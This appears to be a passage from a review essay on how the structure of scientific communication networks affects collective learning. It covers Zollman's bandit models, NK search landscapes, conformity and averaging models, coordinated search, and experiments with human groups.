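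A second experiment used 24 researchers in a complete network, who had all come to favour phlogiston before the evidence changed. Four of them could see the new evidence clearly, and the other twenty received only a faint version of it. Within the simulation's 600 rounds, the twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory only when the researchers shared their support for the theories. When the researchers shared only their predictions, the twenty moved towards oxygen more slowly than when no one communicated. So even a complete network can fail to correct its members if they share the wrong kind of information.

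These experiments do not test premature convergence in Zollman's sense. As Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers in them do not choose experiments, and both theories remain available throughout, so the group never loses its source of evidence. The researchers with the best evidence were also right. If they had been confidently wrong, the same rule for sharing support would have spread their mistake.

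### Can the models advise real communities?

Philosophers call a model "how-possibly" if it shows only that something can happen in principle, and one contrived example is enough for that. Rosenstock and colleagues place Zollman's work among the more ambitious "how-potentially" models, which identify something that might well happen in real communities and deserves investigation. They report that Zollman described his aims in roughly the same way in correspondence. By that standard, an effect that appears only under narrow conditions gives less reason for concern, because nobody knows whether real communities meet those conditions.

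The 2016 draft went further and rejected any use of the models to recommend a particular network. To get such advice, a community would need to know how much data it was going to collect, whether any of its members were biased, and how willing they were to explore. It would also need to know how much the rival theories differed in quality, which is what it is trying to find out. Even then, it could not simply enter these answers into the model, because the model's quantities do not correspond neatly to anything measurable in a laboratory. The draft called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version omits this phrase and says only that the results should lower our confidence in the effect to some degree.

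Zollman had by then qualified his 2007 advice to limit communication when accuracy matters most. In a 2013 survey, which the draft quotes, he wrote that "a remarkable amount depends on the underlying learning problem" and that more communication is better in some situations and worse in others. Both sides therefore reject a general rule in favour of sparse networks, but they differ over how seriously a community with a hard problem should take the danger of agreeing too soon.

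Weatherall and colleagues, who include two of Zollman's three critics, defend a practical use for idealised models. Historians have documented that the tobacco industry selectively promoted favourable studies. A model can add to that record by showing how such a campaign could mislead people who reason well, and when it would fail. This defence depends on independent evidence that the process occurs. For the Zollman effect, that evidence would have to come from experiments and the history of science.

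The narrow range of settings in which the effect appears is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because Rosenstock and colleagues measured how often it appears within a range they had chosen, not among actual scientific problems. Scientists settle easy questions quickly, so the questions that stay open for years are more likely to involve noisy data and closely matched theories. But we cannot tell from the models whether a particular field is in that position, and its members may not know either. For them, gathering more evidence before abandoning an approach is a safer policy than cutting links, because it does little harm if the problem turns out to be easy and does not make them more vulnerable to a biased source.

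## Ways to delay agreement until rivals have been tested

A researcher who firmly favors a theory will keep working on it through a run of bad results, even if she also hears about everyone else's. Karl Popper thought that science needs a limited amount of this dogmatism, because a theory that nobody defends will be dropped before anyone finds out what it can do. Zollman used a model in 2010 to test whether firm opinions can replace sparse links.

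### Firm opinions and sparse links

In this model, each researcher's beliefs are beta distributions, which work like tallies of successes and failures, and she uses the option with the higher share of successes. A larger starting tally makes her opinion firmer. Suppose three researchers all put an option's success rate at 0.5, but one starts with 4 successes and 4 failures, the second with 10 of each and the third with 40 of each. If they all then see 8 successes in 12 trials, their estimates rise to 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52.

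Zollman gave the better option a success rate of 50 per cent and the worse one 49.9 per cent, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. With starting numbers between 0 and 4, a single batch of results outweighed the starting opinion, and the sparser networks were more reliable. He then made starting opinions firmer by raising the upper limit, and compared a cycle, a wheel and a complete network of seven researchers each. Raising the limit to 1,000 changed the results little. At about 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable, though slightly less so than the cycle with weak opinions or the complete network with very firm ones. Above that, the ranking reversed, and with the firmest opinions the complete network was by far the most reliable.

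Firm opinions helped the complete network because its members no longer gave up too early, but they hurt the cycle because too little evidence reached each member to change her mind in time. Suppose six of the seven researchers know that the worse option succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time, and start with a tally of 1,000 successes and 6,000 failures for the better one. Leaving luck aside, each needs to see about 2.5 million trials of the better option before she prefers it. If the seventh researcher tests it and everyone hears her results, all six switch after about 2,500 rounds. In a cycle, only her two neighbours switch then. The next two rely on results from those neighbours and switch after about 5,000 rounds, and the last two switch after about 7,500.

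Zollman concluded that either sparse links or firm opinions can protect a good theory, and he suggests they might have done so in research on peptic ulcers. He also concluded that the two together preserve disagreement indefinitely. His simulations show only that agreement can take more than 10,000 rounds, the point at which he counted a group that had not agreed as a failure. By then each researcher has run ten million trials, so the difference between a very long disagreement and a permanent one would matter little to a real field.

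### Search landscapes

In these bandit problems, an option's success rate never changes, so people cannot improve an approach by working on it. A search landscape allows such improvement. For example, a wheat farmer might have three yes-or-no choices: whether to plant a new variety, whether to irrigate and whether to use fertiliser. The old variety grows tall and falls over if he irrigates or fertilises it, while the new one needs both. The yields below are invented.

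| Variety | Irrigation | Fertiliser | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | No | 6 |
| Old | No | Yes | 5 |
| Old | Yes | No | 4 |
| Old | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| New | No | No | 3 |
| New | No | Yes | 4 |
| New | Yes | No | 5 |
| New | Yes | Yes | 9 |

Erik grows the old variety without irrigation or fertiliser and harvests 6 tonnes. Any single change would lower his yield, so he is on a peak, although not the highest one. Fatima irrigates the new variety but doesn't fertilise it, and harvests 5 tonnes. If she sees Erik's harvest and copies him, both will stay at 6. If she doesn't hear of it and instead tries one random change a year, keeping it only if it helps, she has a one-in-three chance each year of adding fertiliser and reaching 9. She has about a 70 per cent chance of getting there within three years, and Erik could then copy her.

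Unlike Zollman's researchers, who abandon the better option because of misleading results, Fatima would abandon hers because of an accurate one, since Erik's method really is better than her unfinished one. The trap exists because the three choices interact. If each choice added or subtracted a fixed amount regardless of the others, a farmer could settle them one at a time and always reach the best combination.

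Modellers usually build larger landscapes with the NK model, which biologists developed to study how genes work together. N is the number of yes-or-no choices that make up a solution, so 20 choices give more than a million possible solutions. K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. When K is 0, the landscape has a single peak. As K rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, until knowing the quality of one solution doesn't help predict the quality of similar ones.

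David Lazer and Allan Friedman used this model in 2007 to compare networks. Each searcher copies the best solution among the searchers it is linked to, if that solution beats its own. Otherwise, it changes one randomly chosen element of its own solution and keeps the change if it raises the score. Dense networks did best on simple problems. On rugged ones, they improved faster at first because everyone quickly adopted the best solution found so far, but this left few different solutions to develop. A lattice, in which searchers see only their near neighbours, did better on rugged problems in the long run.

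### Whom to copy

Sparse links have this advantage only under certain copying rules. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) placed 100 searchers in ten networks and gave them 200 rounds to search a landscape with 15 choices. Each searcher looked at the solutions of three or nine contacts. Under a "best member" rule, searchers considered the highest-scoring of these solutions, and under a "conformity" rule, the most common one. Under both rules, they adopted that solution only if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a single change to their own.

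On rugged landscapes, sparse networks did better with the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but dense networks did better with conformity. Conformity based on three contacts also outperformed the best-member rule in every network. Conformity slows copying early on, although people often blame it for premature agreement. If three contacts all have different solutions, none is the most common, so the searcher keeps working on her own. A solution spreads only after several people have adopted it, and a dense network then helps good solutions to spread. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that this could explain why dense networks did better in an experiment with human groups, where participants were far more likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts shared it.

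Slowing agreement in one way helped, but slowing it in two ways at once could leave a group worse off, as with the firm opinions in Zollman's model. The groups using conformity achieved the highest average score while still using several solutions, so complete agreement may not always be worth waiting for.

Another option is to copy someone who is doing better, but not necessarily the best. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) compared two communities of 100 searchers with the same starting solutions and links. In one, each searcher copied their best-scoring contact. In the other, each copied a random contact from among those with higher scores than their own. The "best" community was ahead at first, but the "better" community usually reached a higher final score because its members had developed several decent solutions before settling on one. Adding links substantially lowered the "best" community's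 final score but had little effect on the "better" community's.

The "better" rule won in more than 74 per cent of the settings Wu tried, and in every setting where people copied less often than once a round. To explain the exceptions, she imagines a community choosing between a weaker approach that leads, after some work, to a good solution and a stronger one that leads to an excellent solution. Under the "best" rule, everyone takes the stronger approach and eventually finds the excellent solution. Under the "better" rule, the community splits. If those working on the weaker approach finish first, the others may copy their good solution and never find the excellent one. Variety therefore does harm if people copy each other so often that they don't develop their own approaches.

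Unlike cutting links, the "better" rule lets everyone see everything, and copying never lowers a searcher's score. But it gives each person a smaller immediate gain than copying the best would. In a mixed community where 40 per cent followed the "better" rule, those following the "best" rule did well early and later shared the benefits of the others' exploration. A researcher who needs results soon would therefore prefer to follow the "best" rule.

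### Do these mechanisms work in the same way?

Paul Smaldino and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that anything that prolongs the transient diversity of solutions improves the one a group finally settles on, provided that the problem is hard and the members want the same outcome. They find support in several kinds of model, and compare their principle to one in biology. Biologists once listed many separate explanations for the evolution of altruism, and later recognised that all of them work by making cooperators more likely to interact with each other.

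They distinguish between widening the search and slowing agreement. Sorted by their main effect, the mechanisms divide roughly as follows:

| Mechanism | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More varied starting solutions, or a larger team | Widens the search |
| Different methods of searching | Widens the search |
| Changing several elements at once, or trying options at random | Widens the search |
| Copying with errors | Both |
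| Sparse links, or infrequent contact | Slows agreement |
| Firm opinions, or reluctance to switch | Slows agreement |
| Copying only what several others use, or any better solution | Slows agreement |
| Distrust of outsiders | Slows agreement |

The distinction matters when a group begins with too little diversity. Slowing agreement can preserve differences and give people time to develop them, but somebody has to introduce them first. If Erik and Fatima had both started with the old variety and neither irrigation nor fertiliser, keeping them apart would not have helped. No single change improves on that method, so one of them would have had to change all three things at once. A sparse network also can't help doctors learn about a new treatment if none of them is willing to try it.

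Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled how differences between team members can widen a search. In their simulations, each member looks for the highest value on a circle of solutions, using their own pattern of steps. Teams of middling searchers with different patterns could beat more uniform teams of the best individual searchers. Copying errors can also widen a search. In an NK model by Amin Boroomand and Smaldino, searchers who failed to copy an element of someone's solution kept their own version of it, which could produce a new mixture of the two solutions. Final solutions improved with error rates of up to 50 per cent, the highest they tried.

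Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, slows agreement. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor showed in a network model that it can improve a group's final choice. Smaldino and colleagues class this result with the benefits of stubbornness. In Zollman's medical example, Dora would have tried the better treatment again if she had disregarded Clara's bad result. But if she disregarded every bad result, she would keep prescribing the new treatment even if it were worse.

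But delay does not always help. In Barkoczi and Galesic's study, searchers who never copied anyone kept plenty of variety but did worse on rugged landscapes than groups using conformity with small samples, because good solutions did not spread. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, studied problems with a broad, fairly high hump and a slightly higher but narrow spike. Narrowing the spike made a problem harder, because the best of a group's initial guesses was then less likely to lie on the slope leading up to it. Communities generally took longer to agree when their members were more steps apart on average in the network, but neither this distance nor the amount of clustering predicted whether anyone found the best answer. In this model, people move only halfway towards a more successful colleague's hypothesis, and not quite accurately, so copying leads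 them to try new hypotheses and reducing contact can reduce exploration.

The general principle is also hard to refute, because "transient" has no fixed length. If a mechanism helps, one can say it prolonged diversity by the right amount, and if it harms, that it prolonged diversity too much. A testable prediction would have to specify in advance how long diversity should last for a given problem. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity is harmful and that the benefits of different mechanisms may not be additive. The principle is useful for identifying alternatives to cutting links, but a community can't use it to decide which one to choose or how far to take it.

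The benefits of diversity may also go to people other than those who maintain it. Smaldino and colleagues describe a bandit model, published by Wu in 2022, in which a dominant group ignores results from a marginalised group, while the marginalised group learns from everyone. The dominant group takes longer to agree because it uses less evidence. The marginalised group was more likely to reach the truth than in a community without this bias, and the dominant group was less likely to.

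### When success is misleading

Searchers in the NK models know exactly how good each solution is, but scientists usually know only how well a theory fits the data they have. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which relying on that fit can mislead a community. In each simulation, 20 to 200 scientists take measurements in a world of random noise with patches of regular structure. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns from the measurements to make predictions, and scientists can copy parts of each other's networks. A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data already collected, and its actual success is how well it predicts new data from the part of the world it is meant to explain.

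Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that looked successful. On average, a stronger preference went with somewhat higher perceived success (a correlation of 0.17) but almost no change in actual success (−0.05). The average hid two opposite effects, because copying success removed the worst theories but also kept scientists from developing the best ones. Among the worst quarter, the median error was 114 in communities with a strong preference and 168 in communities with none. Among the best quarter, it was 88 with a strong preference and 68 with none.

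Loss of variety is part of the explanation. When the preference was strong, the predictions of scientists working on the same part of the world typically differed by only about a quarter as much as when it was weak. Overfitting also contributed. A theory that matches accidents in its data as well as real patterns looks good, so others copy it. Louis and Dubova used an optimisation program to look for the settings that maximised perceived success. The settings it found tended to combine strong copying of success with the largest networks, which overfit most easily. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at about the 81st percentile for perceived success but the 32nd for actual success.

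Scientists overestimated their theories even when they learned nothing from each other, so copying was not the original source of the error. The size of the overestimate is hard to interpret because Louis and Dubova describe perceived success as an absolute error and actual success as a percentage error. The comparison between the best and worst theories avoids this problem because it uses only actual success. A more important limitation is that all the scientists in a simulation copied in the same way. In a mixed community, a few scientists who ignored apparent success might have preserved enough variety for everyone.

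These results also show that delay has limits. Giving rival theories more time helps if researchers use it to collect data that could expose a fault. If they keep testing every theory on the same kind of data, an overfitted theory can still look best.

### Disagreement that does not end

Some of the mechanisms that delay agreement can also prevent it. In a model by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel, a little distrust between two groups can improve a community's final choice, because each group keeps its own view for longer. With more distrust, the groups may never agree. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show how this can happen among researchers who share all their evidence honestly and want the same thing. Their model keeps Zollman's choice between a familiar option, A, and an uncertain but better one, B, and adds that two researchers trust each other's results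 less the further apart their opinions are.

Researchers who doubt B use A, so they produce no evidence about B. Believers in B keep producing good evidence for it, but as they grow more confident, their beliefs move further from the doubters', so the doubters trust their results less. Once the doubters give these results no weight, nothing can change their minds. O'Connor and Weatherall found that communities could remain divided like this, and that their beliefs were typically less accurate as a result. In an earlier model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, the truth had some influence on every researcher, whatever they believed, and everyone eventually found it. It has no such influence on O'Connor and Weatherall's doubters because they have stopped testing B.

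In a polarised community, some members are still testing the better option, so the community is not locked in. The others could learn from these members if they regained trust in them, but until then many keep using the worse option even though the evidence against it already exists.

O'Connor and Weatherall see the same pattern in the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Lyme disease is a tick-borne bacterial infection treated with antibiotics. Since the 1990s, doctors have disagreed about whether the infection can persist after a short course of treatment and whether long courses help patients who remain ill. Most doctors think not, citing randomised trials that found no benefit from long-term antibiotics. A minority disagree, citing their own patients and studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides apparently want to help patients and can read the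 same articles, but many in the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect that industry interests have biased the majority's research. Depending on which side is right, either some patients are taking long courses of potentially harmful drugs for no benefit, or others are going without a treatment they need.

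## Influential scientists and central direction in the models

Neither side in the Lyme disease dispute can settle it for the other, but in many fields one person or group has far more influence than the rest. Everyone may see their results or follow their opinion, or they may decide what others work on. A laboratory director may have all three kinds of influence, but the models treat them separately because each can mislead a group in a different way. Assigning work can also protect a group, because a director can send people to an approach that nobody would choose on their own.

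### A centre whose results everyone sees

Everyone sees the results of the people in Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, but the royals have no authority and nobody defers to them. Bala and Goyal showed how this can mislead an infinite line of people who each see their own results, those of their two neighbours and those of five royals. Suppose the uncertain action is better and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and everyone starts with a credence of 0.6 that it is better. In the first round, everyone tries it once. If all five royals fail, each person has seen at least five failures and at most three successes. Even two extra failures multiply the odds that the action is better by four ninths, which lowers a credence of 0.6 to 0.4. Everyone then switches to the familiar action, and nobody tries the better one again.

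The chance that all five royals fail is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, however many people there are. In a society of a million, about 600,000 of the first million trials would succeed, which is overwhelming evidence for the better action, but nobody sees more than eight of the results. In Bala and Goyal's simulations of circles of people without a Royal Family, the chance of failure fell roughly exponentially as the circle grew.

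Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a royal family can prevent learning even among strategic agents, who take future payoffs into account.

Bala and Goyal proved that an infinite society with a Royal Family still finds the better action if, for every level of confidence short of certainty, someone starts out more confident than that in the better action. A person with enough confidence keeps testing the better action through almost any run of bad results from the royals, and her own results eventually persuade her neighbours, and then their neighbours. But if everyone's credence starts below some fixed limit short of certainty, a bad enough run can still convert everybody to the worse action, even if they were all fairly optimistic about the better one.

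Zollman's wheel is a small version of the same arrangement, with one hub in place of the royals. It was less reliable than the cycle, and Zollman concluded that this was because it has more links, not because one member is central. A wheel of ten people has 18 links, compared with 10 in the cycle. The complete network, which has no hub but even more links, did worse still. Zollman also measured how unequally the links were distributed in his small networks and found no correlation with success.

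Hubs matter more in very large groups, where additional links do lasting harm only if they lead to the same few people. If the Royal Family were replaced with extra local links, so that each person on the infinite line saw six people on either side, everyone would see twelve others instead of seven. Bala and Goyal's theorem implies that this denser line would settle on the better action, because people far enough apart would still have no source in common.

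The harm also depends on how similar researchers' initial opinions are. Zollman drew his researchers' starting credences from the full range from 0 to 1, so a large group would almost certainly include someone very confident in the better option. A widely read laboratory is more dangerous in a field where most people are mildly hopeful about a new approach and nobody is committed to it.

### A centre whose opinion everyone follows

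People often hear what a colleague thinks without seeing the evidence behind it. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this in 1974. In it, each person starts with an estimate of some quantity and then repeatedly replaces it with an average of the estimates they hear from others and, usually, their own.

Suppose five doctors are estimating the percentage of patients that a treatment cures, and the true figure is 50. One of them, Ines, talks to the other four, who talk only to her. Each doctor gives equal weight to their own estimate and to every estimate they hear.

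| Doctor | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Jakob | 40 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Karin | 45 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Luis | 55 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
| Mona | 60 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 57.7 |

After one round, Ines has the plain average of all five starting estimates, 54, which is the best the group could do if everyone's estimate were equally trustworthy. But the other four have moved towards her original 70, so when she averages their opinions again, she counts her own first guess again and mistakes it for new support. The group ends up at 57.7, almost twice as far from the truth as the plain average.

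Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when a large group that reasons like this will reach the truth. The eventual consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and they call the weight on each person's opinion that person's influence. When links are mutual and everyone weights all the opinions they hear equally, a person's influence is the number of opinions they listen to, divided by the sum of these numbers across the group. Ines listens to five opinions, including her own, and each of the other four people listens to two. Her influence is 5/13, or 38 per cent, while each of the others has 2/13, or 15 per cent.

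A person's influence depends on how much attention they get from others and on how influential those others are. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on a similar principle.

Adding more doctors who talk only to Ines would barely reduce her influence. It would be about 34 per cent with a hundred doctors and would never fall below a third. If everyone's starting error has the same variance, even a million doctors would be only about as accurate as the plain average of nine doctors' estimates, because the others' errors would cancel out but a third of Ines's error would remain.

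Golub and Jackson proved that this is the general obstacle. They assumed that people's starting opinions are independent and correct on average. The population's final opinion then gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the population grows if and only if its most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero. A subgroup of fixed size therefore prevents this convergence if everyone else keeps giving it more than some minimum share of their attention, even indirectly through other people. Whether people end up right does not depend on how quickly they agree.

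Adding links therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In the averaging model, linking all five doctors to each other removes the damage a hub does, and they would settle on 54 after one round. A ring would reach the same figure, because everyone in it also has equal influence, but it would take longer. In Zollman's simulations, linking everyone to everyone made the group less reliable than the wheel.

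The models differ in this way because averaging produces no new evidence. In Bala and Goyal's model, one very confident person can lead a society to the better action by continuing to test it. Golub and Jackson point out that such a person would generally not help in their model, where each person has a single noisy piece of information and the group only combines these pieces. A stubborn doctor would merely pull the average towards her own starting estimate.

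Unequal influence can be useful if the influential people know more. According to Zollman's survey of the field, networks pool opinions most reliably when better-informed people have more connections. Ines has two and a half times as much influence as each colleague, which would be ideal if the variance of her errors were two fifths of theirs. In experiments with people, groups' final estimates have leaned towards the first guesses of their best-connected members.

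### Going along with colleagues

A scientist may also follow her colleagues without believing them, because being the odd one out is uncomfortable. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this motive to the choice between a familiar option, A, and a better one, B. Each researcher estimates each option's success rate, then adds a bonus, k, for every neighbour who used that option in the last round and subtracts k for every neighbour who used the other. She chooses the option with the higher total.

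Even a small k can outweigh the evidence. If k is 0.1, and six of a doctor's nine colleagues use A while three use B, A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.3, so she will use B only if she thinks its success rate is at least 60 percentage points higher than A's. On a cycle, a doctor with one neighbour using A and the other using B is under no net pressure and can follow the evidence.

One set of simulations used groups of ten researchers with randomly chosen links. Each researcher ran five trials per round, and each trial of B had a 55 per cent chance of success. With almost no conformity, 96 per cent of the groups settled on B. With k at 0.1, only 55 per cent of the groups did, little better than chance. With five options and k at 0.5, groups found the best one 19 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from picking at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88 per cent of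 the time.

Some of these groups used the worse option even though members knew the other was better. Weatherall and O'Connor compare these members to Charles Maitland, physician to the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu. In Turkey he had overseen her son's variolation, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox that gave immunity. Back in England, he hesitated to perform it in front of other physicians. When someone like Maitland keeps to the usual practice, his colleagues don't get the evidence that trying the alternative would have given them.

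With k at 0.1, groups on a cycle settled on the better option 87 per cent of the time, and groups on a wheel only 57 per cent. Weatherall and O'Connor explain that the hub has the most influence over others but is also under the most pressure from them. The hub may not be the only reason, because everyone on the rim of a wheel has three neighbours, who can never be evenly split, whereas the two neighbours on a cycle often are.

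Some influential people feel little pressure to conform. In 1722, Lady Mary persuaded Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, to have her two daughters variolated, and the practice then spread quickly among the nobility. The model has no one like the princess, who could influence others while largely ignoring their opinions. Such a person could lead a community to give up a bad practice or to adopt one.

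Conformity helped in one unusual case, in which Weatherall and O'Connor let researchers occasionally ignore their colleagues and act on their own beliefs. In a complete network, strong conformity could then improve the group's choices. It kept people with different beliefs from agreeing too quickly, while their occasional experiments still produced evidence.

### A centre that assigns the work

A director who decides what everyone works on can do more harm or more good than a hub. Suppose she shares every result with her ten researchers but always assigns all of them to the option she currently thinks best. In Zollman's model, a director with a random starting credence would settle permanently on the worse option roughly two thirds of the time, about as often as a researcher working alone. Ten researchers who share every result but choose for themselves would do so 11 per cent of the time,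 because one researcher who still favours the better option is enough to keep it in use.

In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) separates the effect of sharing information from the effect of everyone acting on it in the same way. In the model, one of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers receives a clue naming a box. Each clue has a 20 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and each searcher may open one box. The group succeeds if anyone finds the prize.

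| How the searchers choose | Chance of finding the prize | Average number of different boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| All open the box that most clues name | 38% | 1 |
| All know every clue, choose for themselves, and split the prize if several find it | 60% | 2.7 |
| Each follows their own clue | 83% | 6.2 |
| A coordinator who knows every clue assigns eight different boxes | 86% | 8 |

Pooling the clues raises the chance that the favourite box is correct from 20 to 38 per cent. But if all eight searchers must open that box, the group does much worse than if they had never shared anything. Even a coordinator who ignored the clues and assigned eight boxes at random would do better, succeeding half the time. The group's chance falls by about four percentage points when the first person gives up her own clue to follow the favourite, because someone else's clue already names that box and she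 adds nothing by opening it too.

The coordinator shares all the information too, but keeps every box that any clue names. When two clues name the same box, she sends one of the searchers to a box that nobody has named. Few searchers would choose to go there, because the boxes she assigns have on average an 11 per cent chance of containing the prize, compared with 38 per cent for the favourite. Nakajima therefore regards cutting communication as a second-best way to preserve variety, since it withholds information that a coordinator could use.

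When searchers have independent clues, a coordinator raises the success rate by less than three percentage points over private searching. The advantage grows when they rely on the same source. If each searcher has a 95 per cent chance of copying one common clue, private searching succeeds 26 per cent of the time and coordinated searching succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Researchers who read the same papers and share the same assumptions may therefore need central direction more than others do, even if nobody has told them to agree.

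A reward could spread effort the same way without anyone assigning the boxes. If the prize goes only to someone who finds it alone, a searcher gains nothing by choosing a box that others are searching. In every stable arrangement where each searcher settles on one box, the group covers the same boxes that a coordinator would choose, apart from ties. In science, however, this rule would not reward confirming a colleague's discovery, and Nakajima notes that it might be hard to establish who deserves the credit or to prevent collusion.

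Nakajima is an investor and the paper is a preprint, but parts of the model are simple enough to check by hand. For example, the chance that at least one of eight independent clues is right is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83 per cent. The more serious doubt is how closely research resembles opening boxes. The searchers get only one attempt, so a group that opens the wrong box cannot try another. One look also settles what is in a box, so sending more people to the same box adds nothing, whereas in research they may help an approach succeed or expose its faults. The model shows how a rule requiring a single answer wastes effort, but it does not include the misleading test results that cause premature convergence in Zollman's simulations.

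A director could also prevent that kind of failure by assigning one of ten researchers to keep testing B whatever anyone believed, and making sure everyone saw the results. Bad luck might still turn all ten against B for a while, but evidence would keep accumulating until they knew whether it was better. Recovery would be slow, because one researcher produces a tenth as much evidence as ten. If B were worse, that researcher would have about one fewer success per thousand trials at Zollman's original settings.

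Individual researchers have little reason to volunteer to work on approach B when they think it is worse. A director can spread the burden across the whole group, but this works only if she keeps people assigned to B after she, too, has concluded from the results that it is worse.

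## Experiments with groups of people

Simulated researchers follow the modeller's rules for copying, exploring and trusting one another, and small changes to those rules can reverse the ranking of networks. Experimenters have therefore put people into networks to see what they choose to do. Most of these experiments compare "efficient" networks, in which information takes few steps to get from one person to another, with "inefficient" ones, in which it takes many. An efficient network need not be dense, because a few long-distance links can shorten the paths between people as much as many local ones.

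### Guessing numbers and searching a map

*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an experiment in which people guessed numbers, received a score for each guess, and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one version, two different solutions were equally good, but members of a group still tended to settle on similar ones. In two other versions with different scoring rules, networks with more long-distance links did better when the problem needed little exploration, as when the scores form one smooth hill and higher scores lead towards the best guess. Networks made up of local cliques did better when the problem needed broad exploration. This agrees with Lazer and Friedman's simulations, in which sparse links helped only on rugged landscapes. However, a single number is a very simple kind of solution. Cliques also both lengthen the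 paths between people and give neighbours more contacts in common, so it is hard to tell which of these helped.

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) used a harder search and got a different result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people chose points on a map with hidden payoffs, which had one highest peak and many lower ones. Each person saw where three others had looked and what they had earned, and could copy their choices exactly. The game lasted 15 rounds, according to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), which reused data from 232 of the games. The experiments compared eight networks, in which the average distance between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps.

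Groups in the more efficient networks earned more, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem thought to favour inefficient networks. They also found that people in contact with each other generally did better than the same number of people working alone.

Later authors have cited this experiment for opposite conclusions. Zollman's survey lists it among studies in which limiting information can improve a group's performance. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, cite it to support the claim that inefficient networks are better at complex problems. Barkoczi and Galesic, and He et al., correctly cite it as evidence for efficient networks.

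However, we can learn little about density from this result, because every person in all eight networks had exactly three neighbours. Each network therefore had 24 of the 120 possible links, a density of 0.2, so Mason and Watts compared only networks that are sparse by Zollman's standards. Zollman and colleagues note that clustering would rank the eight networks in much the same order as distance does, so the less efficient groups may have done worse because people's neighbours all knew each other.

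A group could also earn more without being more likely to find the best solution. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports that the efficient networks had only a slight advantage in finding it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short paths helped people earn more, but weak evidence about whether they changed a group's chance of finding the best solution.

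In an abstract for a talk on a game with these rules, Mason (2011) reported that individuals did better by using solutions that others had found, while the group did better if its members explored. This is the public-goods problem from the bandit models, and it appeared among people who had not been told about it.

### Data scientists on a ring

The strongest experimental support for inefficient networks comes from Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020). They recruited 180 people trained in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. In that problem, a model could include or leave out each of 14 variables, giving 2^14 = 16,384 possible models. The value of including one variable depended on which others were already in the model, and the landscape had many separate peaks. In each of 15 rounds, participants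 could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model. They earned up to $10, depending on the accuracy of their predictions.

Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with a new problem and two groups that began with the same set of models. Seven trials used groups of ten and the eighth used groups of 20. One group in each trial was a complete network, and in the other each person was linked to the four nearest people on a ring. The ring's best model was better than the complete network's in all eight trials, by 20 per cent on average. Four of the eight rings found the best possible model, and none of the complete networks did. If the two networks were equally good, the chance that the same one would do better in all eight trials would be 1 in 128.

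As in the simulations, the complete networks started faster. After the first round, their members' models were on average 69 per cent better than those on the rings, because 64 per cent of members had immediately copied the best one available. But by the eighth round, 58 per cent of people on the rings had a better model than anyone in the matching complete network, and by the end 84 per cent did. People explored equally often in both kinds of network, but those on the rings started from more varied models and so found 36 per cent more distinct ones. In the trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in detail, nearly everyone on the ring had adopted the best model by the end, so the diversity was transient, as it is in the simulations.

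Brackbill and Centola designed the experiment to match the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's simulations. If a participant tried a change that made their model worse, the program restored the old one. A person on a low peak could therefore leave it only by copying someone. Members of the complete networks saw the four best models in the whole group, while people on the rings saw those of their four neighbours. Everyone therefore had the same amount to read, but all members of a complete network saw the same few models. Brackbill and Centola acknowledge that studies without these features have produced conflicting results. They defend the design as representative of work under strong pressure to improve at every step, such as medicine in places where doctors fear lawsuits. Their simulations also suggest that occasional moves to worse solutions would not change the result much.

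### Why the search experiments disagree

The two experiments differed in much more than their networks.

| | Mason and Watts | Brackbill and Centola |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 16 | 10 or 20 |
| Links per person | 3 in every network | 4 on the ring, everyone in the complete network |
| Average steps between people | 2.20 to 3.87 | 1.67 on a ring of ten, 1 in the complete network |
| Ways to explore | Choose any point on the map | Add or remove one variable |
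| After a worse choice | Take the lower payoff for that round | Return to the previous model |
| What people saw of others | Choices and payoffs of three neighbours | Models of four neighbours, or the group's best four |
| Better performance | Shorter paths | Longer paths |

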